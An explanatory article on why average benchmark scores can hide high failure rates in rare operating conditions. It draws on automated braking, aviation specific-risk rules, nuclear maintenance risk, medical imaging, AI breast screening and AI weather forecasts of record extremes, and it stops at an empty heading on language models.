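# Using average benchmark performance to set safety margins for specific operating conditions

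## Benchmarks, hazards and the assurance question

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that engineers use to measure and compare automated systems. The benchmark score is usually a single average, the share of all test cases that a system handles correctly. An image classifier that labels 970 of 1,000 photographs correctly scores 97%. Developers use these scores to choose between designs and track progress from year to year. Buyers and officials often take them as a sign of how far they can rely on a system.

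Safety decisions tend to concern narrower conditions than a benchmark average covers. A car maker whose braking system has an excellent score may have to decide whether the system can operate on a wet road with the sun low ahead, when glare can blind a camera and the car takes longer to stop. A good average over many conditions may or may not justify trust in that one. Whether it does also affects the safety margin engineers need there, which is the gap between the performance the situation requires and the performance the system can reliably deliver.

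### A braking system and its test record

An automated emergency braking system applies the brakes when a collision threatens. *Safe AI*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, uses the example of a system that continually senses its surroundings by machine learning (software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule), assesses the situation and then starts a manoeuvre.

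Suppose engineers test such a system on 100,000 encounters with obstacles, and the system succeeds if it brakes in time. It fails in 100 encounters, so its benchmark score is 99.9%. The test also includes 100 encounters in which the sun was low over a wet road. The score would be the same whether the system failed in all of those encounters or none of them.

Low sun on a wet road is an operating condition, meaning a set of circumstances in which a system operates. The description must be exact enough for two engineers to count the same cases, so "low sun" needs a figure for the sun's height above the horizon, and "wet" needs a measure of water on the surface. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises an international standard that provides a hierarchical vocabulary for such descriptions. The share of an operating condition is the fraction of all cases that fall under it, here 100 in 100,000,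 or 0.1%.

That figure describes the test set, and the share on the road may be quite different. The operational profile records how often each operating condition occurs in actual use. A delivery fleet that heads west at the end of rainy winter afternoons may meet low sun on wet roads far more often than once in 1,000 encounters, while a fleet that works only at night will never meet it.

### Hazard, risk and the limits of intended use

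A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car that approaches a stopped lorry without braking is in a hazardous state, though harm may not follow because the lorry may pull away or the driver may swerve.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition covers both rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, and more frequent harms of moderate severity, such as a car crash. If one multiplies the two quantities, a fault that injures one person every 10,000 hours carries the same risk as a fault that injures a hundred people every million hours. A benchmark score does not account for severity, so a missed obstacle at walking pace and one at motorway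 speed each count as one of the braking system's 100 failures.

No system is free of risk, so the committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society accepts, known as the tolerable risk. That level depends on how the system is used. The committee notes that people accept a different level of risk from an aircraft in commercial service than from the same aircraft in military service.

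Engineers also limit a system to the operating conditions for which they designed it, called its operational design domain. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, gives the example of an automated motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. The question about low sun on a wet road does not arise for that system as long as it stays off wet roads. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who cannot show sufficient assurance within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further.

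Excluding a condition means losing service in it, and the system must also recognise the condition in order to avoid it. The National Academies committee describes a driving system designed only for freeways, by day and in good weather. Such a system would need a detector that checks position, light, fog and rain, and if the detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors that can threaten safety. In the braking example, the sun may blind the same camera that should recognise the glare.

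A safety case brings these pieces together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the braking system, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in passenger cars on public roads in daylight. Subordinate claims might address glare, rain and sensor faults, each supported by track tests or analysis.

The evidence in such an argument can be aggregate or situation-specific. Aggregate evidence, such as a benchmark score or a fleet's crash rate, pools results over many operating conditions. Situation-specific evidence, such as a hundred runs on a flooded test track at sunset, consists of tests, analysis or experience that bear directly on one condition.

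### A best estimate and an assurance

A best estimate of a risk is the most plausible single figure, given what someone knows. Assurance is justified confidence that the risk is below a stated limit. Even when nobody disputes the data, the best estimate can be below the limit without enough evidence to provide assurance.

If one team records 1 failure in 1,000 trials and another records 100 in 100,000, both have the same best estimate of the failure rate, 0.1%. But only the second team can claim assurance that its rate is below a limit of 0.2%. A system that fails at exactly the limit would have one failure or none in 1,000 trials about 41% of the time, so the first team's result is weak evidence that its system is better than that. Over 100,000 trials, a system at the limit would fail about 200 times and practically never as few as 100.

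This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will encounter in use. Running more trials does not help ensure the second. For software that must detect unfamiliar objects, the National Academies committee notes that engineers can estimate the error rate from objects held back from training only if those objects are representative of future surprises, which nobody can test before deployment.

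Whether someone needs a best estimate or assurance depends on the decision. An insurer that covers a whole fleet can price its policies using a best estimate of the average crash rate, but a company about to send cars into low sun on wet roads needs assurance about that condition. Without other evidence, its engineers might use the overall failure rate of 0.1% as their best estimate for that condition. That rate is a precise average because it comes from 100,000 cases, but only 100 of those cases involved low sun on wet roads.

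Assurance also requires a limit on risk, which European law sets for driverless vehicles by comparison with human driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, treats a risk as unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. This wording, from a text that the Commission has since amended, can be read in two ways. "Overall" suggests one total for the whole domain, in which good driving in dry daylight could make up for poor driving in glare, whereas "comparable" suggests that automated and manual driving should be compared under similar conditions.

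Other parts of the regulation cover individual conditions rather than the total. Manufacturers must document how they selected "critical scenarios" for validation. This category includes conditions of exceptionally low probability, so a condition can't be left out of the evidence just because it is rare. The examples in the legal definition include heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras.

### Who has to decide

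Developers face the assurance question first, when they set the boundary of the operational design domain and again when they release a product. In the United States, car manufacturers largely answer it themselves because they certify their own vehicles against federal standards, whereas in the European Union an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. According to the National Academies committee, the US aviation regulator generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The committee wants a general shift from investigating safety after accidents to having manufacturers prove it before broad use.

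International rules for cars have moved in that direction. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. These require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers do this through a safety case, reviewed by an approval authority or a designated assessor, and that the standard is a competent and careful human driver.

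The draft text required manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which the system is to operate, but it set no quantitative performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An assessor reviewing the evidence on low sun therefore has to judge whether it is sufficient without a numerical pass mark.

Hospitals face this question when they buy a system. According to the National Academies committee, developers of medical imaging systems often train them on patients from a university hospital, and another hospital then uses them on a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Patients who were rare in the training data may be common at the second hospital, so error rates rise there even though the published score was correct for the population it was measured on.

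Finally, operators make decisions from day to day. A driverless taxi company may have to decide within minutes whether to keep its cars on the road when a shower clears just before sunset.

### Comparing models and controlling harm

The National Academies committee says its most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Much of the difference lies in what each group uses numbers for. Benchmarks exist to compare models, whereas safety metrics serve to measure or control what the committee calls "an essential operational variable or outcome". If two braking systems face the same 100,000 encounters and one fails half as often, the ranking is informative even if no real road has that mixture of encounters. But a claim that risk lies below a limit has to hold for the roads on which people will drive.

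Training, like the benchmark, emphasises average performance. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over all the training data, and the National Academies committee explains that they tend to reach a low average by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. If so, a rare condition is likely to have an above-average failure rate. The committee concludes that current learned components rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events" and cannot guarantee consistent performance in every operating condition.

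The National Academies committee compares the best accuracy on ImageNet, a well-known test of object recognition, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The best accuracy is 97.0%, or 30 million errors in a billion images, while the requirement is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because ImageNet errors are mislabelled photographs, few of which would hurt anybody, while safety requirements this strict are usually expressed as dangerous failures per hour of operation. Still, it shows that no plausible rise in this kind of score would meet the requirement by itself.

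Safety engineers do not expect a single component to meet it either. The committee's remedies include radar and laser sensors that still work when a camera fails, and components that report their own uncertainty so that the system can slow down. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the record of a seminar of engineers and researchers, describes a "safety metric" for a learned component as a contradiction in terms because safety belongs to the whole system. It proposes attaching metrics to requirements instead. Carnegie Mellon University's textbook chapter *Safety* likewise advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable part and to build a safe system around it.

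If the camera misses a lorry that the radar detects, the braking system may still stop the car. But if the camera recognises the lorry correctly half a second late, an image benchmark would record a success, even though the car could still hit the lorry on a wet road.

The National Academies committee proposes that future test sets divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each one. Developers would then have to bring the risk below a set tolerance across a range of assumptions about how often the scenarios occur. Verification would also proceed scenario by scenario. For the braking system, low sun on a wet road would have its own result and severity, and the system would have to pass for the westbound winter fleet as well as for the average driver.

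The report is limited as evidence because it covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, not chatbots, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Benchmark scores have risen since then. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank that draws on the report, maintains that guarantees of real-world reliability have not risen with them, but this is a general judgment about the field, not a measurement under particular operating conditions. The committee concludes more cautiously that general performance metrics are "not generally sufficient for evaluating safety", which leaves open the possibility that they are sufficient in some circumstances.

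## Average risk and the risk in one condition

How much a general score reveals about performance in one operating condition depends mainly on how common that condition is. A system that performs poorly in a common condition is unlikely to score well overall, but one that fails completely in a rare condition may still do so.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Suppose engineers assign every test case to exactly one operating condition. Each condition then has a share and a condition-specific failure rate, which is the probability of failure given that the condition holds. Multiplying the two gives the condition's contribution to the overall failure rate, and the overall rate is the sum of the contributions:

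*overall failure rate = (share of condition 1 × failure rate in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × failure rate in condition 2) + … and so on for every condition*

No contribution can be negative, so no single contribution can exceed the total. Dividing the total by a condition's share therefore gives an upper limit on the failure rate there:

*failure rate in condition c ≤ overall failure rate ÷ share of condition c*

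The braking system fails in 0.1% of cases overall, and low sun on a wet road also makes up 0.1% of cases. The system could therefore fail in every one of those low-sun cases and still score 99.9%.

The limit falls as the share rises:

| Share of all test cases | Highest failure rate compatible with a 99.9% score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

If half of the encounters took place in dry daylight, the system failed in at most 0.2% of those. By the same arithmetic, conditions in which the system fails at least 10% of the time can make up no more than 1% of the test set, because a larger share would produce more than 100 failures by itself. The score therefore rules out a system that is very weak in many common conditions, but nobody can use it to find the rare conditions in which the system is weak.

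A better average score does little to limit the possible failure rate in low sun. Low sun accounts for 0.1% of encounters, so to guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.2% there from the score alone, engineers would need an overall rate of at most 0.001 × 0.002, or two failures in a million encounters. The system's actual rate is 500 times higher. A test of 100,000 encounters would have to produce no failures, since a single failure could be among the 100 low-sun cases and make the rate there 1%. Even then, 100 successes may be too few to establish a low underlying rate.

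The upper limit is a worst case that the system reaches only if every failure falls in the same condition. Engineers may have good reasons to expect failures to cluster in low sun, such as the effect of glare on a camera, but those reasons come from knowledge of the system, not from the score.

### A different mix of conditions

An overall failure rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as the system. Suppose the engineers find that the braking system failed in 50 of the 100 low-sun encounters and in 50 of the other 99,900. Its overall score is still 99.9%, but its failure rate is 50% in low sun and about 0.05% elsewhere.

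Suppose that low sun on wet roads makes up 5% of encounters for the delivery fleet that heads west on winter afternoons. Out of 100,000 encounters, 5,000 would occur in low sun, and the system would fail in 2,500 of them. It would fail about 48 more times in the remaining 95,000. The fleet's overall failure rate would be about 2.5%, which is 25 times the rate in the test, with the same cameras and software. A fleet that never meets low sun would have a rate of about 0.05%, half the published figure, as long as its other driving is no harder than the rest of the test.

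The calculation needs separate results for each condition. Engineers who had only the score and the shares could calculate just a range of possible failure rates. The westbound fleet would fail in about 0.095% of its encounters if none of the 100 test failures occurred in low sun, and in 5% if all of them did. The top of this range is more than 50 times the bottom.

It also assumes that each condition-specific rate is the same on the road as in the test. That may not hold, because "low sun on a wet road" covers a range of situations. If the fleet usually drives with the sun five degrees above the horizon and the test mostly had it at fifteen, the 50% rate reflects a different mix of sun angles from the fleet's, and the fleet could do worse.

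### When a comparison reverses

Differences in the mix of driving conditions can also mislead someone comparing two systems. In the table below, two companies each report 10,000 encounters from their own roads, and system A has driven in low sun four times as often as system B.

| Condition | Failures of system A | Failures of system B |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
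| All other conditions | 8 of 8,000 (0.1%) | 19 of 9,500 (0.2%) |
| Total | 208 of 10,000 (2.08%) | 119 of 10,000 (1.19%) |

System A fails half as often as system B both in low sun and in all other conditions, yet its overall failure rate is nearly twice as high. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because difficult cases make up a much larger share of system A's encounters. If both systems drove system B's roads, A would fail in about 0.6% of encounters and B in 1.19%.

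The same thing can happen to one system over time. A company may improve its software in every condition and still have a higher overall failure rate because it has started operating in rain or at sunset. Another company's record may improve only because it has stopped driving on difficult roads.

Simpson's paradox cannot occur when both systems are tested on the same cases, which is one advantage of a fixed benchmark. But the benchmark ranking can still be wrong for a particular user. Suppose a rival to the original braking system is tested on the same benchmark and fails in 10 of the 100 low-sun encounters and 150 of the others. It scores 99.84%, slightly below the original's 99.9%. But in the westbound fleet, the rival would fail in about 0.64% of encounters and the original in about 2.5%. The rival is the better choice for any fleet that meets low sun on wet roads in more than about one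 encounter in 400.

Comparing systems one condition at a time works well when the systems can't influence the condition, such as the position of the sun, but it can mislead when they help cause it. For example, a car that follows others too closely will get into more emergencies. Engineers will miss that fault if they compare only the share of emergencies in which each car stops in time. They would also need to count emergencies per kilometre.

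### Which decisions need the average

The average is the right quantity for estimating total harm across a population when the mix of conditions stays the same. If cars in one city meet a million obstacles a year in the same mix as the test, the expected number of braking failures is 1,000, whether or not the failures cluster in low sun. A regulator who can only approve the system everywhere or ban it everywhere needs this number.

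If some failures do more harm than others, the sum has to include severity. Each condition then contributes its share times its failure rate times its average harm per failure. Suppose a failure in low sun does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, perhaps because the cars are on faster roads. If each group has 50 failures, low sun accounts for half of the failures but about 91% of the harm.

The decision whether to operate now should be based on the failure rate in current conditions, not the average rate. For example, a taxi company may have to decide whether to keep its cars out when a shower clears just before sunset. If the cars will meet 20 obstacles before the sun goes down, the company would expect 0.02 failures at the overall rate of 0.1%, but 10 at the low-sun rate of 50%.

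If the company can stop and start its service, even someone who cares only about total harm needs to know the failure rate in each condition. Suspending the service in low sun on wet roads would give up 0.1% of its encounters and avoid half of its failures. An excellent average may show that running the service all the time is better than never running it, but that does not justify running it in those conditions.

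Whether a suspension reduces harm also depends on what people do instead. If passengers drive themselves into the setting sun, the company needs to know how often human drivers fail in the same glare, and it can't learn that from their average crash rate either. The risk also falls unevenly on people. A pedestrian who crosses a west-facing street every evening faces far more than the average risk, and safe driving elsewhere doesn't reduce it.

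### Average risk in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators have formal rules for both quantities. The basic measure is the average probability per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines it as the number of times engineers expect a particular failure to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

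The permitted average probability of a failure depends on its severity. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the airplane, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure is one in 10 million for a hazardous failure, which might seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins. The guidance treats these figures as a supplement to engineering judgment, and the regulations separately forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

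Even within this system of averages, the FAA restricts what manufacturers may average over. Under its guidance, if a failure would be catastrophic only in one phase of flight, the limit applies to that phase "rather than allowing the risk to be averaged out". Engineers divide the probability of such a failure per flight by one hour, however long the flight. Suppose a failure would be catastrophic only during landing and has a probability of one in 100 million per landing, on flights that last ten hours on average. Dividing by one hour gives one in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the limit. Dividing by all ten hours would give one in a billion per hour, which would appear to meet the limit.

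The guidance treats weather similarly. For an airplane designed to land in very low visibility, engineers should usually assume a probability of 1 that it will meet such visibility. They can't discount a high failure rate in fog because fog is rare. If car makers followed this rule for a braking system designed to work in low sun, the system's 50% failure rate in low sun would have to meet the safety limit by itself.

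For some other conditions, the FAA lets engineers account for rarity. For example, it accepts a probability of one in 100 per flight hour for icing from unusually large supercooled drops, while ordinary icing has a probability of 1. These figures can be quite uncertain. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the guidance lists both an older figure of one in 100 flights and a later research estimate of four in a million.

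Engineers who multiply the probability of a condition by the probability of a failure must also check that the two are independent, or allow for the connection. In the braking example, glare causes many of the failures, so engineers should multiply the 0.1% share of encounters with low sun by the 50% failure rate in low sun. The result is one failure in low sun per 2,000 encounters. Using the overall failure rate of 0.1% instead would give one in a million, which understates the risk by a factor of 500.

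### Specific risk and hidden failures

The average risk over a fleet's whole life can conceal individual flights on which the danger is much greater. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve of a thrust reverser, a device that slows an airplane after landing by redirecting engine thrust. A short circuit combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died in the crash, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal for new certification rules.

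Engineers call the undetected first failure a latent failure. When the FAA reviewed service reports, it found other cases in which an airplane had flown with a latent failure and was one failure away from a catastrophe. In one case, a fire extinguisher switch would not have worked in an engine fire. An accident rate does not count these flights, because the second failure never happened.

Regulators and manufacturers struggled to agree on how to deal with this. A working group that began in 1993 could not finish its deliberations by 1998 and recommended methods based on average risk. Other groups, working on engines and flight controls, proposed different criteria for latent failures. In 2006 the FAA therefore asked a new advisory group of manufacturers and regulators to define "specific risk" and recommend a consistent approach.

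The report accompanying the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2008) defines specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". Average risk is the risk across a baseline population of airplanes over their entire lives. A specific risk can be above, below or equal to the average. It becomes a "specific risk of concern" when the airplane is one failure away from catastrophe, or when the risk on that flight exceeds the average-risk limit for hazardous or catastrophic failures.

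Besides latent failures, the group's list of relevant conditions included worn parts, unusually long flights or diversions, and known faults with which an airline may still dispatch an airplane. The group excluded conditions outside the airplane's design, such as volcanic ash. According to the minutes, representatives of Boeing and GE Aviation questioned whether every decision had been a real consensus, and the group's co-chair acknowledged that no airline operators had taken part. The committee nevertheless accepted the report without dissent.

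The eventual rule came 18 years after the task began. In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), section 25.1309(b)(5) applies to any catastrophe that would result from two failures, either of which could remain latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- it is impractical to make the design more tolerant of faults;
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which the FAA's guidance puts on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour or less;
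- the latent failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

These requirements apply in addition to the average limit of one in a billion. Suppose a latent failure is present on one flight in a million, and the second failure has a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. The product is one in a billion, so the combination meets the average limit. But on a flight with the latent failure, the people on board face a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour, so the design fails the second requirement. The arithmetic is the same as in the braking example, with the share of flights that have the latent failure in place of the share of encounters in low sun.

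The third requirement limits how often airplanes fly in the weakened state. Engineers multiply a part's failure rate by the longest time a failure could go unnoticed, so a valve that fails once in a million hours needs a check at least every 1,000 hours to stay within the limit of one in 1,000. A design cannot be at both new limits, because one in 1,000 times one in 100,000 is one in 100 million, ten times the permitted average. According to the FAA guidance, if a latent failure has a probability of one in 1,000, the remaining risk must be about one in a million per flight hour.

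The guidance gives several examples of combined failures for a 2.5-hour flight. In one, a latent failure can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and has a probability of four in 1,000. That breaks the limit on latent failures, even though the probability of both failures together is only one in a billion. Another example has half that combined probability, and its latent failure has a probability of just one in 100,000, but it breaks the limit on remaining risk because the second part fails twice in 100,000 hours.

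The new limits reflect what good existing designs achieve. According to the FAA's proposal, the advisory group chose "remote" because typical components in such systems are that reliable, and a stricter standard might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable service records. The group also found that the probability of a latent failure between inspections very rarely exceeded one in 1,000. Neither number was calculated from how much risk a passenger should accept on one flight. The rule allows a risk up to 10,000 times the average limit for catastrophic failures when a latent failure is present.

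### Nuclear plants during maintenance

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when operators repair equipment while a reactor is running. Regulators usually summarize a plant's risk by its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) described in a staff paper how this baseline could stay low while maintenance caused brief "spikes" in risk by taking several pieces of equipment out of service together. A plant could have such spikes while complying with every regulation. In 1999 the NRC amended its maintenance rule to require operators to assess and manage these risks.

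The NRC definitions for this work compare two figures. One is the core damage frequency with no equipment out for maintenance, and the other is the frequency for the plant's actual configuration, which counts everything out of service as unavailable. The difference between them is the incremental core damage frequency. Multiplying it by the fraction of a year that the configuration lasts gives the incremental core damage probability:

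*added probability = added yearly frequency × hours in the configuration ÷ 8,760*

A plant might have a baseline risk of one in 100,000 per year that rises to one in 1,000 per year, 100 times the baseline, while a pump and a backup generator are both out of service. Ten hours in that condition adds a probability of about 1.1 in a million, or roughly 11% of the baseline risk for a year. A week adds 19 in a million, nearly twice the baseline risk for a year.

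The yearly average is again a weighted sum, with the risk in each configuration weighted by the share of the year the plant spends in it. Tracking both the average and the risk in each configuration lets an operator avoid the most dangerous configurations and limit the time spent in the others. The aviation rule also limits both how often the weakened state occurs and how dangerous it is, but the nuclear calculation can track a plant's risk from day to day.

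The method depends on a detailed and accurate model of the plant. Core damage is too rare for engineers to count accidents in each configuration, so they calculate its frequency from the reliability of pumps, valves and power supplies and how these depend on one another. An NRC task group found that existing screening worksheets could wrongly rate risky maintenance configurations as "green", the lowest level of concern, and that the risk notebooks for individual sites lacked the detail to assess plants with several pieces of equipment out of service. The group recommended a separate assessment process for maintenance.

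## Measured gaps between average and hard-condition performance

An overall score only limits how badly a system can perform in a rare condition, and a real system may do much better than that limit. Researchers have measured the actual gap by scoring the same systems on all cases and then on a difficult subset. They found wide gaps in medical imaging and language models. In weather forecasting, one team reported a wide gap in April 2026, but by October two other teams had found that newer models keep their advantage in record heat.

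### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Hidden stratification occurs when a medical imaging system performs well on average but poorly on a subgroup that its labels do not distinguish. The term comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019), which traces the problem to overly coarse labels. "Lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A classifier could miss most tumours of a rare kind, and a test set with the same coarse label would not reveal it.

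The team looked for such subgroups in three ways. Experts can label the test images in more detail and score each subgroup separately, or search the system's errors for patterns. A program can also group similar images without labels, so that researchers can compare error rates between groups. The team found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. This is the largest difference they found when looking for differences, so most subgroups probably differ by less.

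Classifiers often fail on a subgroup because they have learned a shortcut. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical images with incomplete patient records, these shortcuts include artefacts specific to one hospital and signs of how doctors have already treated the patient. A classifier for collapsed lungs might learn to recognise the drain that doctors insert as treatment. It would then do well on treated patients and poorly on untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis.

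A hospital can calculate separate results by age, sex or scanner, but only for characteristics in its records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines failures linked to properties of the image signal that clinical records omit. Programs that flag unusual images tend to miss these failures because the differences between images are subtle. Grouping images by the network's internal representation may not reveal them either. Training makes the network insensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in scanner settings, so the images that cause failures may not form a distinct group.

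Some training methods try to reduce error in the worst subgroup instead of average error. But *Beyond Metadata* explains that these methods typically assume developers already know the subgroups or can approximate them. Similarly, engineers can measure a condition-specific failure rate only for conditions they have thought to describe.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

In breast screening, researchers can define a difficult group of cases precisely, although only in hindsight. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two scheduled screenings, after the earlier screening found no cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an analysis of 13,896 past examinations, gives the proportion of cancers to which an AI system assigned its highest risk score:

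| Type of cancer | Number | Received the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 949 | 92.7% |
| Interval cancer | 305 | 40.0% |
| All cancers | 1,254 | 79.9% |

The system also gave that score to about 9% of examinations without cancer. If half of the cancers were interval cancers, the average would be about 66% instead of 79.9%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar gap for Transpara, a program that correctly classifies most screen-detected cancers and about half of interval cancers.

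The gap overstates the system's weakness, because radiologists' own results define the two groups. Every screen-detected cancer was visible enough for radiologists to find, while some interval cancers may not have been visible at all at screening. The 40% also represents 122 cancers that screening had not detected but the system gave its highest score. When the researchers set the system to raise as few false alarms as the first radiologist, it found 68.3% of all cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%. The two could still have missed cancers in different women.

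The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random to screening with or without AI support. The software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped them interpret the images. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

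*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger that AI improves cancer detection overall than that it reduces the number of cancers screening misses.

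The advantage of AI in the trial may hold across different groups of women, but the overall result cannot establish this. At the interim stage, equal groups of about 40,000 women would have had roughly 244 detected cancers with AI and 204 without it. For a subgroup with a tenth of the women, the expected numbers would be about 24 and 20. Even if AI helped that subgroup as much as everyone else, the AI group would have fewer detected cancers by chance about one time in four. A trial large enough to measure an average benefit may be far too small to confirm it for women with an uncommon type of breast tissue.

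### Record-breaking weather

Weather researchers have far more data on rare conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts calculates from the equations of physics. The main AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which learn from past weather.

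The team defined a record as a value more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 in the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events was much smaller.

Across all weather over land in 2020, the three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). GraphCast and FuXi also forecast temperature better at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data.

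Two teams challenged this interpretation in October 2026: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues in *Beyond the record*. Their main objection is that the AI models forecast an average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one.

Suppose there are equal chances of 36°C and 42°C in a place where the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 39°C, even if it estimates the odds exactly. It will therefore never predict a record, and will be 3°C too low whenever one occurs. A simulation that produces 36°C or 42°C with equal probability will predict a record half the time.

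This can explain why the AI models predicted too few records and underestimated them, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. In the example, the simulation is wrong by 6 degrees on half of the record days. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is 4.2 degrees across all record days, compared with 3 for the average forecast. Zhang and colleagues also anticipated part of the objection by running a second comparison on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, whether or not the actual weather did. HRES still performed better.

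The choice of reference data may explain more of the gap. Researchers usually score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, commonly either ERA5, which the AI models learned from, or the European Centre's operational analysis, which HRES starts from. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 at a lead time of two days, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the evidence for a gap is stronger for wind than for temperature.

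Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the physics-based ensemble on all temperatures and 24% better on heat records. GenCast scored 17% better on all temperatures and 21% better on records. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

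A standard statistical correction removed part of this difference. The physics-based ensemble then missed only 9–16% of records, although its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the AI models. The results also depend on the reference data. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage and did worse on some measures. The operational analysis had about 796,000 records and ERA5 about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

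Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, but 50–52% of heat records at the stations were hotter than every forecast in their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A city could reasonably prefer the AI forecasts on this evidence, but it could not assume they would warn of most local heat records.

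Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on weather from 2022. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% when forecasting heat records two days ahead. Their advantage grew to 55–62% for temperatures at least two standard deviations above the record. The standard deviation here is that of the month's hottest temperature from year to year.

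Much of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. At the level of the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was broken. On the heat records that occurred, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and 18% worse at two standard deviations beyond the old record. Only 28 cases were that extreme, too few for a firm conclusion. For cold records that far out, all four AI models forecast the events that occurred better than the ensemble did.

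A score for a hard condition is also an average, so it can hide differences that matter to users. An emergency service that opens shelters in extreme heat mainly needs to know how often forecasts miss such heat, while a factory that shuts down at every warning also needs to know the false-alarm rate.

### Language models and missing facts

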